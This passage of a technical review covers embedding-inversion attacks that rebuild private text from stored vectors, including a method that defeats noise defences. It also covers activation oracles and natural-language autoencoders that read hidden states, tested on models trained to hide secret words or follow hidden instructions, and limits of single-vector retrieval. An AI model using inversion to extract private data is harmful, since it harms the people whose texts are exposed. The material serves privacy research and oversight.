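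Neither study counted how often each kind of detail survives at each length, but the errors in short texts suggest which details are lost first. Morris and colleagues found that the attack recovers common words better than rare ones, and that it often gets brackets and dashes wrong even though they are common. In the sentence about Nabo Gass, the attack took longer to recover the day and the town than the name and the country. As a text gets longer, the attack probably loses punctuation and exact phrasing first, then dates, numbers, unusual names and technical terms, and last the topic and the common words. These limits apply to one attack on embeddings made for search, and a vector made for storing text can hold far more tokens.

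Reconstruction depends on more than the length of the text. Morris and colleagues trained separate networks to rebuild 32-token and 128-token texts from ada-002 embeddings, but released only the 128-token network. When Seputis and colleagues used it on web passages cut to 32 tokens, it recovered only 4.8% exactly, compared with 60.9% for the unreleased 32-token network. They had no clear explanation and concluded that the attack is sensitive to length. But the same 128-token network rebuilt the much shorter Quora questions almost perfectly, so short length alone doesn't explain the failure. One possible reason is that the shortened passages broke off in mid-sentence, which the network had rarely seen in training. As with a probe, a failed reconstruction may reflect how the network was trained as much as what the vector contains.

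The attack can also work on text that doesn't make sense, such as passwords. Without any training on passwords, the network for ada-002 recovered 36% of easy passwords from a real leak, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The network for GTR-base recovered none.

### Noise and rounding as defences

Search depends mostly on large differences between embeddings and exact reconstruction on small ones, so a database owner can try to prevent reconstruction by blurring the small differences. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the GTR-base embeddings. Search quality fell by about 2%, but the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell to 13% of its original value. Stronger noise damaged search as well.

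Seputis and colleagues confirmed this and also tested rounding each number to 8 bits, which doesn't require choosing a noise level. For a collection of arguments, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while the search score stayed at 0.281. For Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3, again with no loss in search. They warned that an attacker who knew about the rounding might train a network to get around it.

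Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built such an attack against noise. They attribute Vec2Text's failure to the fresh noise that the embedding model adds every time in their set-up, which means that the stolen embedding and the guess's embedding both contain noise. For vectors of 768 numbers, the difference between the two noises has a typical length of 0.39. As a guess approaches the true text, the real difference between the embeddings shrinks towards zero but the noise doesn't, so the second network ends up correcting errors that aren't there. The attacker could embed the guess many times and average the results to reduce its noise, but this wouldn't reduce the noise in the stolen embedding.

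Wang and colleagues therefore train a network to remove the noise first. This normally requires pairs of noisy and clean vectors, and the attacker has only noisy ones. They solve the problem with a formula from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. If y is a noisy vector of d numbers, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and h is the network that removes it, then

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

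equals, on average, the squared distance between h(y) and the clean vector. The term div h(y) measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input. Since the formula doesn't contain the clean vector, the attacker can train the network to make it as small as possible.

Suppose each input is a single number, the noisy values have an average square of 5, the noise has a variance of 1, and h multiplies its input by a. The formula then averages 5(a − 1)² + 2a − 1, which is smallest at a = 0.8. The attacker has thus found the best possible multiplier without seeing a clean value. It is the best because the clean values have an average square of 4, which is four fifths of 5.

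The table gives BLEU scores for two open embedding models, with the same noise level of 0.01.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Noise, attack trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Noise, attack trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Noise, attack removes noise first | 48.8 | 31.5 |

Training the attack on noisy embeddings helps only a little, but removing the noise first restores more than 70% of the original score for both models. When Wang and colleagues doubled the noise for GTR-base without retraining the attack, the attack still scored 39.7. The attacker has to know the noise level, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

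So most of the apparent protection came from testing noise against an attack that did not account for it. Rounding to 8 bits may have the same weakness, since von Strauss's results suggest that it usually leaves vectors distinct. But Wang and colleagues tested only noise, so it is still unknown how well rounding resists an attack trained specifically against it.

### Newer commercial embedding models

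The 2023 results were for embedding models that companies have since replaced. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at either end.

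| Texts | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Newer models are not safer by default. The OpenAI model was the easiest to attack in every category. It also has the longest vectors, but length may not be the reason, because the models differ in many other ways.

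These figures can't be compared directly with the 92% from 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time. With those settings, the attack recovered 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, the model used for the 2023 result. A more thorough search would probably raise all of these rates.

The high rate for health-related texts also calls for some caution. The texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records, and Elaasar and Lopes had selected them by keywords such as "symptom" and "treatment". Many follow common patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so a network that has learned these patterns could guess much of the wording. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how well the attack would do without the right embedding, so it's unclear how much it relied on guessing.

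They also measured similarity in meaning, using another language model to compare the words of the original and the reconstruction. Ordinary prose scored above 87 out of 100 for all three embedding models, while code scored between 47 and 68. But a reconstruction can score high even when a detail has changed. In one of their examples, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about its symptoms and treatment. The problem is worse for code, where a small change can stop a program from working. A function that added two numbers came back with "return" twice and no sum.

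### Attacks with fewer requirements

Vec2Text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings, and days of training, for each embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reviews newer attacks that need neither. In these attacks, a general-purpose language model proposes texts, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The attacker still needs access to the embedding model.

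The texts such methods find may have little in common with the original wording. Wang and colleagues tried one on noisy embeddings from GTE-base. Its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the target but a BLEU score of only about 1. Very different texts can evidently have similar embeddings, so a close match between embeddings doesn't prove an attacker has found the right words.

Keeping the choice of embedding model secret offers limited protection. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker can often identify the model behind a search system from a list of candidates. The attacker sends unusual queries, such as random strings of letters, and checks which candidate would have retrieved the same documents. This works if the attacker has a copy of the documents, for example because they are public.

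Some systems for searching scanned documents divide the image of each page into about a thousand patches and store a vector for each. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) trained an image generator to redraw pages from these vectors. Text-recognition software could read 47% of the original words in the redrawn pages, and about the same share of numbers, capitalised words and acronyms.

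Storing a page's vectors in random order cut word recovery to about 8% without affecting search. But each vector carries traces of its patch's position on the page, which another network could use to restore the order. With the order restored, a search with the redrawn page ranked the original first among 19,252 pages 93.5% of the time, up from 3.8%. Merging groups of similar vectors also cut word recovery to about 8%, and Liu and colleagues found no way to undo that.

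## Can another model describe in words what a representation holds?

Unlike a probe, a language model that accepts vectors as input can answer questions that nobody had in mind when training it, such as what a conversation is about or which word another model is avoiding. Its answers are easy to read but hard to check, because a fluent model can write a plausible description of a medical note without using the vector.

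### Putting a vector into a prompt

Researchers can insert a vector from one model among the token vectors of another. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a row of question marks followed by a question, with one question mark for each hidden state they want to ask about. After the describing model's second layer, they add a rescaled hidden state v to the model's own vector h at each question mark:

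h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the formula scales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model writes an answer.

An unmodified language model describes representations poorly, so the describer, usually a copy of the model under study, needs training. The 2024 method LatentQA used artificial conversations in which opening instructions gave the assistant a personality, such as a pirate's. Researchers recorded the hidden states from the instructions or later parts of the conversation, inserted them into the describer, and trained it to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

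Karvonen and colleagues added two kinds of training data. The first was yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. For the second, which requires no labels, the describer predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. They trained on about a million examples in total and called the trained describer an activation oracle.

The oracles were tested on models with secrets. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from hidden states alone, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. On another task, where a model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text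 did better than the oracle.

### Newer oracles

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles often gave vague answers and invented details when pushed to be specific. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers in such tests were too generic to check, and an oracle's stated confidence barely predicted whether its answer was right.

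Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the LatentQA data. Many of its questions have answers that are hard to find in the hidden states, so training on them may reward guessing. For training, they instead had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that the text of the first part would not answer. With this and other changes, such as reading five layers instead of one, the score on their own tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

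One way to filter out guesses is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. Oracles trained for narrow tasks never beat simple linear probes, so a probe is still the better choice if the property is known and labels are available.

### Checking a description by reversing it

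Anthropic's method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains two networks together and needs no questions or answers. The first network describes a hidden state in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the first network's reward.

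Both networks are first trained on summaries of the text before the recorded token, which is enough to explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states. After joint training, they explain 60 to 80% for three Claude models. The unexplained variance could still matter, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

The descriptions can help explain a model's errors. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it treated the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But the descriptions also contain false details, such as a particular king in a text that mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means.

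Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction does not show that a description is true. If the first network wrote "tulip" for every patient with a fever and "rose" for every patient without one, the second network could learn this code and rebuild the vectors perfectly. In practice, the initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style make such an obvious code unlikely, but neither checks whether individual claims are true.

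Two later papers try to reduce false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains the second network to model the whole range of vectors that would fit a description, instead of predicting a single one. This slowed the growth of false claims during training while keeping the gain in useful information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims and let the describer use several layers and positions. In its experiments, long training could make descriptions worse for some auditing tasks, so a rising reconstruction score does not guarantee a more useful description.

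### Does the describer need the vector?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether describers reveal anything about a model beyond the text it was given. They first used a standard test of describers, with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A LatentQA describer working from the hidden states of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, as did the same language model when given the original text and no hidden states. With a model from Mistral, the describer scored 61% and the text-only model 68%.

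The researchers then trained a network to reconstruct the text from the hidden states and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This also averaged about 64%. The describer may therefore only be recovering the country's name from the hidden states and supplying the currency from its own knowledge. It would still have to read the vectors, but it would extract only the input, which the researchers already had.

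To separate what the two models know, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the target model on their biographies. The describer reads the target model's hidden states. In one version, the people's countries and tastes matched the associations of their names. In a second, they shuffled these attributes between people, and in a third they made up the attributes too. The table gives accuracy averaged over six attributes, such as country and favourite food.

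| Invented people | Describer with hidden states | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 33% | 15% |
| Attributes shuffled | 4% | 1% |
| Attributes made up | 0% | 0% |

The describer did well only when it could guess the attributes from the name. Part of its lead in the first row probably comes from its shorter answers, since only the first 20 tokens counted. For people whose attributes had been shuffled, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the ones the target model had learned.

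The reverse test is more damaging. Li and colleagues trained a describer on facts about made-up people, then gave it hidden states from a model that had never learned those facts. A faithful describer should have failed, but this one averaged 27% accuracy, about the same as its 24% in a separate test where the target model did know the facts. Some correct answers were luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the target model's knowledge evidently made little difference.

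Karvonen and colleagues reply that the facts may be hard to find in these hidden states by any method. Li and colleagues' own linear probe averaged only 25%. In a new version of the test with shuffled attributes, Karvonen and colleagues' target models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared in yes-or-no questions, so the models' knowledge was fragile. Oracles that had never learned the facts averaged about 14% on three open models, compared with 5% for untrained describers. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles averaged 35%.

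An oracle could gain some of those points by naming popular foods and sports. The secret-word result is stronger evidence that the oracle reads the representation, because the word appears nowhere in the text and there are thousands of possible words. Together, the two papers suggest that describers can read something a model has learned, but that they use their own knowledge instead when reading is difficult, and their answers don't show when this has happened.

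### Controls that separate reading from guessing

If most patients on a ward have a fever, a describer that always answers "fever" will usually be right, regardless of the vector it receives. Three controls can detect this and subtler kinds of guessing.

1. Remove the vector. A describer that gets only the question shows how far general knowledge goes, and one that also gets the original text shows how much anyone could work out without looking inside the model.
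2. Swap the vectors. If the describer receives another patient's vector, its answer should change to fit that patient. The "fever" describer fails this test, but one that merely recovers the original text passes it.
3. Ask about facts that cannot be inferred, such as a secret chosen at random and taught only to the target model. Neither the text nor general knowledge will then give the answer.

Swapping also gives reconstruction scores a baseline. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares rebuilt vectors with hidden states from unrelated cases, because even unrelated states can have a high cosine similarity.

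These controls can only show that a successful description came from the vector. A failed description, like a failed probe, could mean either that the information is missing or that the method failed to extract it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a concept's presence in a hidden state and an oracle's ability to put it into words.

### Describing clinical trials from their embeddings

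A description is easiest to check when the original text is available. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to write about clinical trials from the embeddings of their abstracts. A small network with two layers first converts each embedding z into a vector that the language model can take in place of a token:

W₁ σ(W₀ z + b₀) + b₁

Here the W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ is the ReLU. The training tasks included rewriting the abstract, summarising it in plain language and listing five differences between two trials.

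The rewritten abstracts had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.87 to the originals, compared with 0.82 for the best version of Vec2Text, the attack from the previous section. Vec2Text uses a smaller language model and had to reconstruct each section from its own embedding. But 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated trial abstracts are. It also doesn't show whether the drug, the dose and the result are right, since even opposite instructions can have very similar embeddings.

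In another test, Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of two trials and had ctELM write an abstract from the result, describing a trial that never took place. Two medically trained members of the team then tried to tell such abstracts from real ones. They chose wrongly in 44% of 50 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They mistook a Vec2Text abstract for the real one in only one of 50 pairs, although Vec2Text was reconstructing real trials. Because ctELM can write convincingly about a trial that doesn't exist, the plausibility of its abstracts is not evidence that they are accurate.

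Editing the embedding gives better evidence that ctELM reads its input. Ondov and colleagues found one direction that separates trials on men from trials on women, and another that separates trials on children from trials on older adults. Adding a multiple of one of these directions to an embedding changed the sex or age of the participants in the generated abstract, and smaller multiples sometimes produced mixed groups or intermediate ages. Since the instruction to ctELM stayed the same, the change in the text must have come from the embedding. This shows that ctELM reads age and sex from the embedding, but not that it reads finer details such as doses.

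### What happens when the reader knows what to look for

A describer's answer also depends on how much the question reveals. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, measured this in a study of filler tokens, meaningless tokens such as a row of dots placed between a question and its answer. Some large models answer better with them. On sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%, apparently because the model used the hidden states at the dots for intermediate steps.

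Brauer and colleagues used the model's final matrix to compute token scores from hidden states in the second half of its layers, a technique called the logit lens. For each question, they subtracted the average scores across all questions and summed the differences over layers and dots. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens, rather than the vectors themselves, to another language model, which had to say what the first model had been working on without seeing the question or the answer.

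In one task, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had to give the last letter of a state's or country's capital, so the hidden step was the city's name. The table shows how often the reader's first guess was right with instructions to name any "thing" and with instructions to name a city.

| Reader and list of tokens | Asked for any thing | Asked for a city |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, right list | 62.1% | 84.3% |
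| Claude Sonnet 4.6, list from another question | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, right list | 63.6% | 77.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, list from another question | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Naming the category raised Sonnet's accuracy by 22 points, with the hidden states unchanged. The swapped lists show that the reader wasn't just guessing from the hint. The hint probably helped it choose between candidates in the list, such as a city and its state. When the hidden step was a chemical element, the hint made almost no difference to Sonnet, which was already nearly always right within two guesses. Researchers comparing two describers therefore need to give both the same hints, and those who don't know what to look for should expect the lower accuracy found without a hint.

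The reader can also fill gaps with its own knowledge. In a task where DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of two elements, those numbers were the top two number tokens in 35% of cases, but Sonnet named both in its first two guesses 82% of the time. When Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers from the list, Sonnet's score fell to 36%. When they instead replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still scored 39%, presumably because the list still contained element names, from which Sonnet could reasonably infer the numbers using its own knowledge.

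Brauer and colleagues also checked that DeepSeek V3 uses what it stores at the dots. They copied the stored attention data for the dots from one sum into another that differed only in the fact to be recalled. On the second sum, the first sum's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th among possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

### Can a description recover a model's reasons?

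When one model describes another's hidden state, a stated reason for a decision is harder to check than a number or a city's name, which is either right or wrong. The hidden state can include several considerations, only some of which affected the decision, and a describing model that is given the situation can invent a sensible reason for almost any choice.

Bauer and colleagues asked oracles why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, which comes close to testing whether oracles can identify a model's reasons. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 for correctness when given the last 50 hidden states, up from 1.26 when given only the last one. The same language model scored below 2.10 when it answered from the full text, so the oracle passed one version of the first control. But 2.10 is a low score, and the questions did not involve a secret that the text could not reveal.

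In an experiment with a simple game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers incurred a penalty instead of earning a reward. They turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden state, which changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld point out that this shows a causal link but does not show that the state was the model's belief about rewards. The state could equally have represented the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would have had the same effect.

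They raise the same objection to descriptions that report a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Such descriptions are more common for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less common when researchers make the tests more realistic. But a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern, and Devbunova's experiments showed that a probe can detect that look rather than suspicion.

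In a more direct test by Bazzani and Mossing, a description has to reveal whether a hint misled the model. Their improvements to the method raised scores on this and their other tests, which makes this the most promising approach so far. But a describer could detect a misleading hint in the text and predict from that alone that the model followed it. To meet all three controls, researchers would have to give the same hint to models that differ only in whether they learned in training to follow it, then swap the models' hidden states and check whether the description changes. Existing results do not establish that a describer can recover a model's reason for a decision under those conditions.

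## Which distinctions are lost when documents are searched by a single vector?

Dense retrieval finds documents by comparing embeddings. An encoder converts each document into one vector in advance, and the search system stores these vectors. When a query arrives, an encoder converts it into a vector of the same length, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector.

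If all vectors have length one, a document's score is the dot product of its vector with the query's vector, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the document's vector. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum, but with weights fitted to many labelled examples of one property. A search system has to take its weights from the query encoder, which receives only the words of the query. A fact can therefore be easy to recover from a document's vector with a probe, while the search ranks the document far down because the query's vector gives more weight to something else. For some sets of relevant documents, there may be no query vector that would rank them first.

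### A lower bound on the number of dimensions

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions an embedding needs for a search to be able to return any k of n documents. For every set of k documents, there must be a query vector that ranks those k above all the others. They also require the lowest-scoring relevant document to beat the highest-scoring irrelevant one by a margin of at least 2γ.

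Take two different sets, S and T, with query vectors u_S and u_T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. If their vectors are vᵢ and vⱼ, the margin requires

u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ

Adding the two gives

(u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ

A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2 because both document vectors have length one. So the length of u_S − u_T, which is the distance between any two query vectors, must be at least 2γ.

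Now put a ball of radius γ around every query vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. There is one small ball for each of the C(n, k) possible sets, so

C(n, k) · γᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ

and therefore

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and k = 10, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ possible sets of 10 documents, and the natural logarithm of that number is 123.05. Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which they consider roughly standard for existing models, and this makes the denominator log 11, or about 2.398. Dividing gives 51.3, so an embedding needs at least 52 numbers.

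Current embeddings have about 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, and the bound rises slowly with the size of the corpus, reaching only 90 for ten billion documents. The bound also assumes that a search must be able to return every possible set of documents. QUEST, a set of 3,357 test queries, has 20 relevant documents per query in a corpus of 325,000, which allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ different sets of 20. In most of those sets, the documents have nothing in common that anyone would search for. Weller and colleagues reply that users increasingly combine conditions with "and" and "or", which can connect documents that no earlier query had connected.

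### Why the margin matters

The first version of the bound had no margin and used the sign-rank, roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which every relevant document can score above zero and every irrelevant one below. Weller and colleagues replaced this version because mathematicians had already shown in 1985 that the sign-rank for this problem depends only on k. *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding result for search, which is that 2k dimensions are enough with dot products and 2k + 1 with cosine similarity, however many documents there are.

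The construction is simplest for k = 1. Give each document a different number t and the vector (t, t²). To find the document with t = a, use the query vector (2a, −1), which gives the score

2at − t² = a² − (t − a)²

The score is highest when t = a, so two dimensions are enough for any number of documents. For larger k, the document vectors contain the powers of t up to t²ᵏ. The query can then give each document a score that falls as the product of its squared distances from the k relevant values increases, so only the relevant documents get the top score.

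But the scores are extremely close together. If a million documents have evenly spaced values of t between 0 and 1, the right document scores only 10⁻¹² higher than its neighbours, and slight rounding would change the ranking. For a similar construction with k = 10, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a margin of about 10⁻¹²⁶, a difference between scores that no practical system could store.

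A larger margin makes search robust to small changes in a document as well as to rounding. It also helps search handle queries outside the original set. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if every set of k documents can be retrieved with margin γ, then every set of up to k + 2γk documents can also be retrieved. With k = 10 and γ = 0.1, this covers sets of up to 12 documents.

The margin, which is the gap between the lowest relevant score and the highest irrelevant one, also has a limit that more dimensions can't raise. It is at most the gap between the two groups' average scores, which is at most the distance between the average vector of the relevant documents and that of the rest. For some sets of k relevant documents, this distance is no more than about 1/√k, for the same reason that the averages of larger samples vary less. A later version of Wang and colleagues' paper gives the exact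 ceiling, which approaches 1/√k in a large corpus.

This changes the meaning of some striking figures in Weller and colleagues' paper. For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, they list minimum dimensions of 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. But the largest possible gap in any number of dimensions is about 0.1 for k = 100 and 0.03 for k = 1,000. A gap of 0.2 is impossible for k above about 25.

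Bangachev and colleagues also show that reaching the largest possible margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). Because the logarithm grows slowly, a much larger corpus needs only slightly longer vectors.

### Training the vectors directly

A bound only rules out embeddings that are too short, so Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions training needs in the best case. Without an encoder or text, they trained the numbers in the query and document vectors directly to retrieve every possible pair of documents. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training could no longer get every pair right. With 4 dimensions the limit was 10 documents, with 20 it was 120, and with 45 it was 626.

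A cubic curve fitted to these limits and extended to real embedding sizes predicts a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. By this estimate, even the longest embeddings are too short for web search if every combination of documents has to be retrievable.

Extrapolating from 45 dimensions to 4,096 is risky, and the limits also depended on the training method. Weller and colleagues used the usual contrastive loss, which compares each relevant document with all the others. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. With this loss, the vectors needed only slightly more than the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Wang and colleagues got a similar result by making each query vector the average of its documents'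 vectors. This left far fewer values to train, but the number of dimensions needed still grew at most logarithmically.

Weller and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss does worse because it rewards the widest possible margin, though they note that this loss usually works better for text. But in Bangachev and colleagues' tests, the sigmoid loss produced larger margins than the contrastive loss. The cubic curve therefore describes the limits of one training method, and the number of dimensions needed in principle is much lower.

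### The LIMIT test

To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists just under 50 things that an invented person likes, such as quokkas or Hawaiian pizza. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. Those two always come from the same 46 people, the smallest group that can give every query a different pair (46 people form 1,035 pairs). A small version of the dataset contains only the documents for these 46 people.

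The table shows recall, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top results. The last row shows the recall that a random order would give.

| System | Full version, top 100 | Small version, top 2 | Small version, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever 8B | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GritLM 7B | 12.9% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 8.3% | 29.5% | 85.2% |
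| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 3.3% | 19.4% | 76.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Random order | 0.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% |

On LIMIT, the six single-vector models found less than a fifth of the relevant documents even among their top 100 results. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not predict this. Qwen3 Embedding scored highest of the six on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, while Promptriever, which did best on LIMIT, had the second-lowest BEIR score.

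BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. In effect, its vectors have one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so "quokkas" can't interfere with "pizza". But it can't match different words with the same meaning. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embedding. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

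The queries are easy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly. Many search systems use a model like this as a reranker, which reads and reorders the top results from a faster search but can't recover documents that the faster search missed. Given Promptriever's top 100 results on the full version, a perfect reranker would miss 81% of the relevant documents.

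A shortage of dimensions cannot explain these failures either. Weller and colleagues' experiment with free vectors shows that the small version fits in 12 dimensions, and the models have at least 1,024. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions would be enough in theory even for the full version, because each query has only two relevant documents.

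### Why models fail a task that fits in 12 dimensions

Two studies disagree on whether models do poorly on these documents because they have never seen similar ones. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples with different items. Recall in the top 10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%, so they rejected this explanation. S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random into training and test sets, and recall in the top 10 rose from about 1% to about 40%. They concluded that unfamiliarity was a major cause.

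The random split may explain much of this difference. The answers to all of LIMIT's queries come from the same 46 people, so a model trained on some of the queries can learn to rank those people first for any query. Ranking them first in random order would give a recall of 22% in the top 10. In a newer test with the same weakness, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 700 of the queries (*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, 2026). The model learned those perfectly but had a recall of only 6.8% in the top two on the other 300, compared with 4.3% for the same random ranking.

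S and colleagues found that training on LIMIT also made single-vector models worse at ordinary search. On MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches, their recall in the top 100 results fell by more than 40%, compared with about 1% for models with one vector per token.

S and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the items caused the low recall. Some items are similar, such as iced tea and black tea, and many consist of several tokens. When they used only dissimilar, single-token items, single-vector recall in the top 10 rose from about 1% to only 3%.

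Another possible cause, which researchers call drowning in documents, is that as a corpus grows, more irrelevant documents score higher than the relevant ones by chance. A simplified calculation, similar to one by S and colleagues, illustrates this. Suppose every item has its own random vector of length one with 1,024 numbers, and a person's vector is the sum of the vectors for 48 items. The query is the vector for quokkas. The one person who likes quokkas scores 1, plus or minus about 0.21 from chance overlaps with the other 47 items. Everyone else scores 0, plus or minus about 0.22. The right person almost always outscores any one other person, but among 50,000 people about 26 will score higher by luck.

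With a separate vector for each item, the chance overlaps don't add up. The best accidental match among 48 items typically scores only about 0.07, far below a true match's score of 1. S and colleagues derive the same advantage for documents with ℓ items. The probability that a random irrelevant document outranks the relevant one shrinks exponentially with d/ℓ for single vectors, but with d/log ℓ for multiple vectors. In their test on real data, adding a million web passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, lowered single-vector recall in the top 10 by roughly 20%.

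Drowning can't fully explain the poor results on LIMIT. With 4,096 numbers per vector, summing random vectors would almost never rank a wrong person above a right one. Real embeddings of that length do far worse, so the encoders must be using their dimensions poorly for this task.

### Could a better query vector find the documents?

Wikum and colleagues tested whether retrieval errors came from the document vectors or the query vectors. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. The table gives results for Qwen3-Embedding-4B on five of their 20 datasets. Recall here is the share of relevant documents found when the system returns as many documents as there are relevant ones.

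| Dataset | Best query vector found | Model's own query vectors | After training, on new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100% | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Biology questions from BRIGHT | 95.4% | 7.3% | 18.9% |
| SciFact | 100% | 63.2% | 76.6% |
| Quora questions | 98.4% | 77.2% | 77.0% |
| TREC-COVID | 73.7% | 48.0% | 47.0% |

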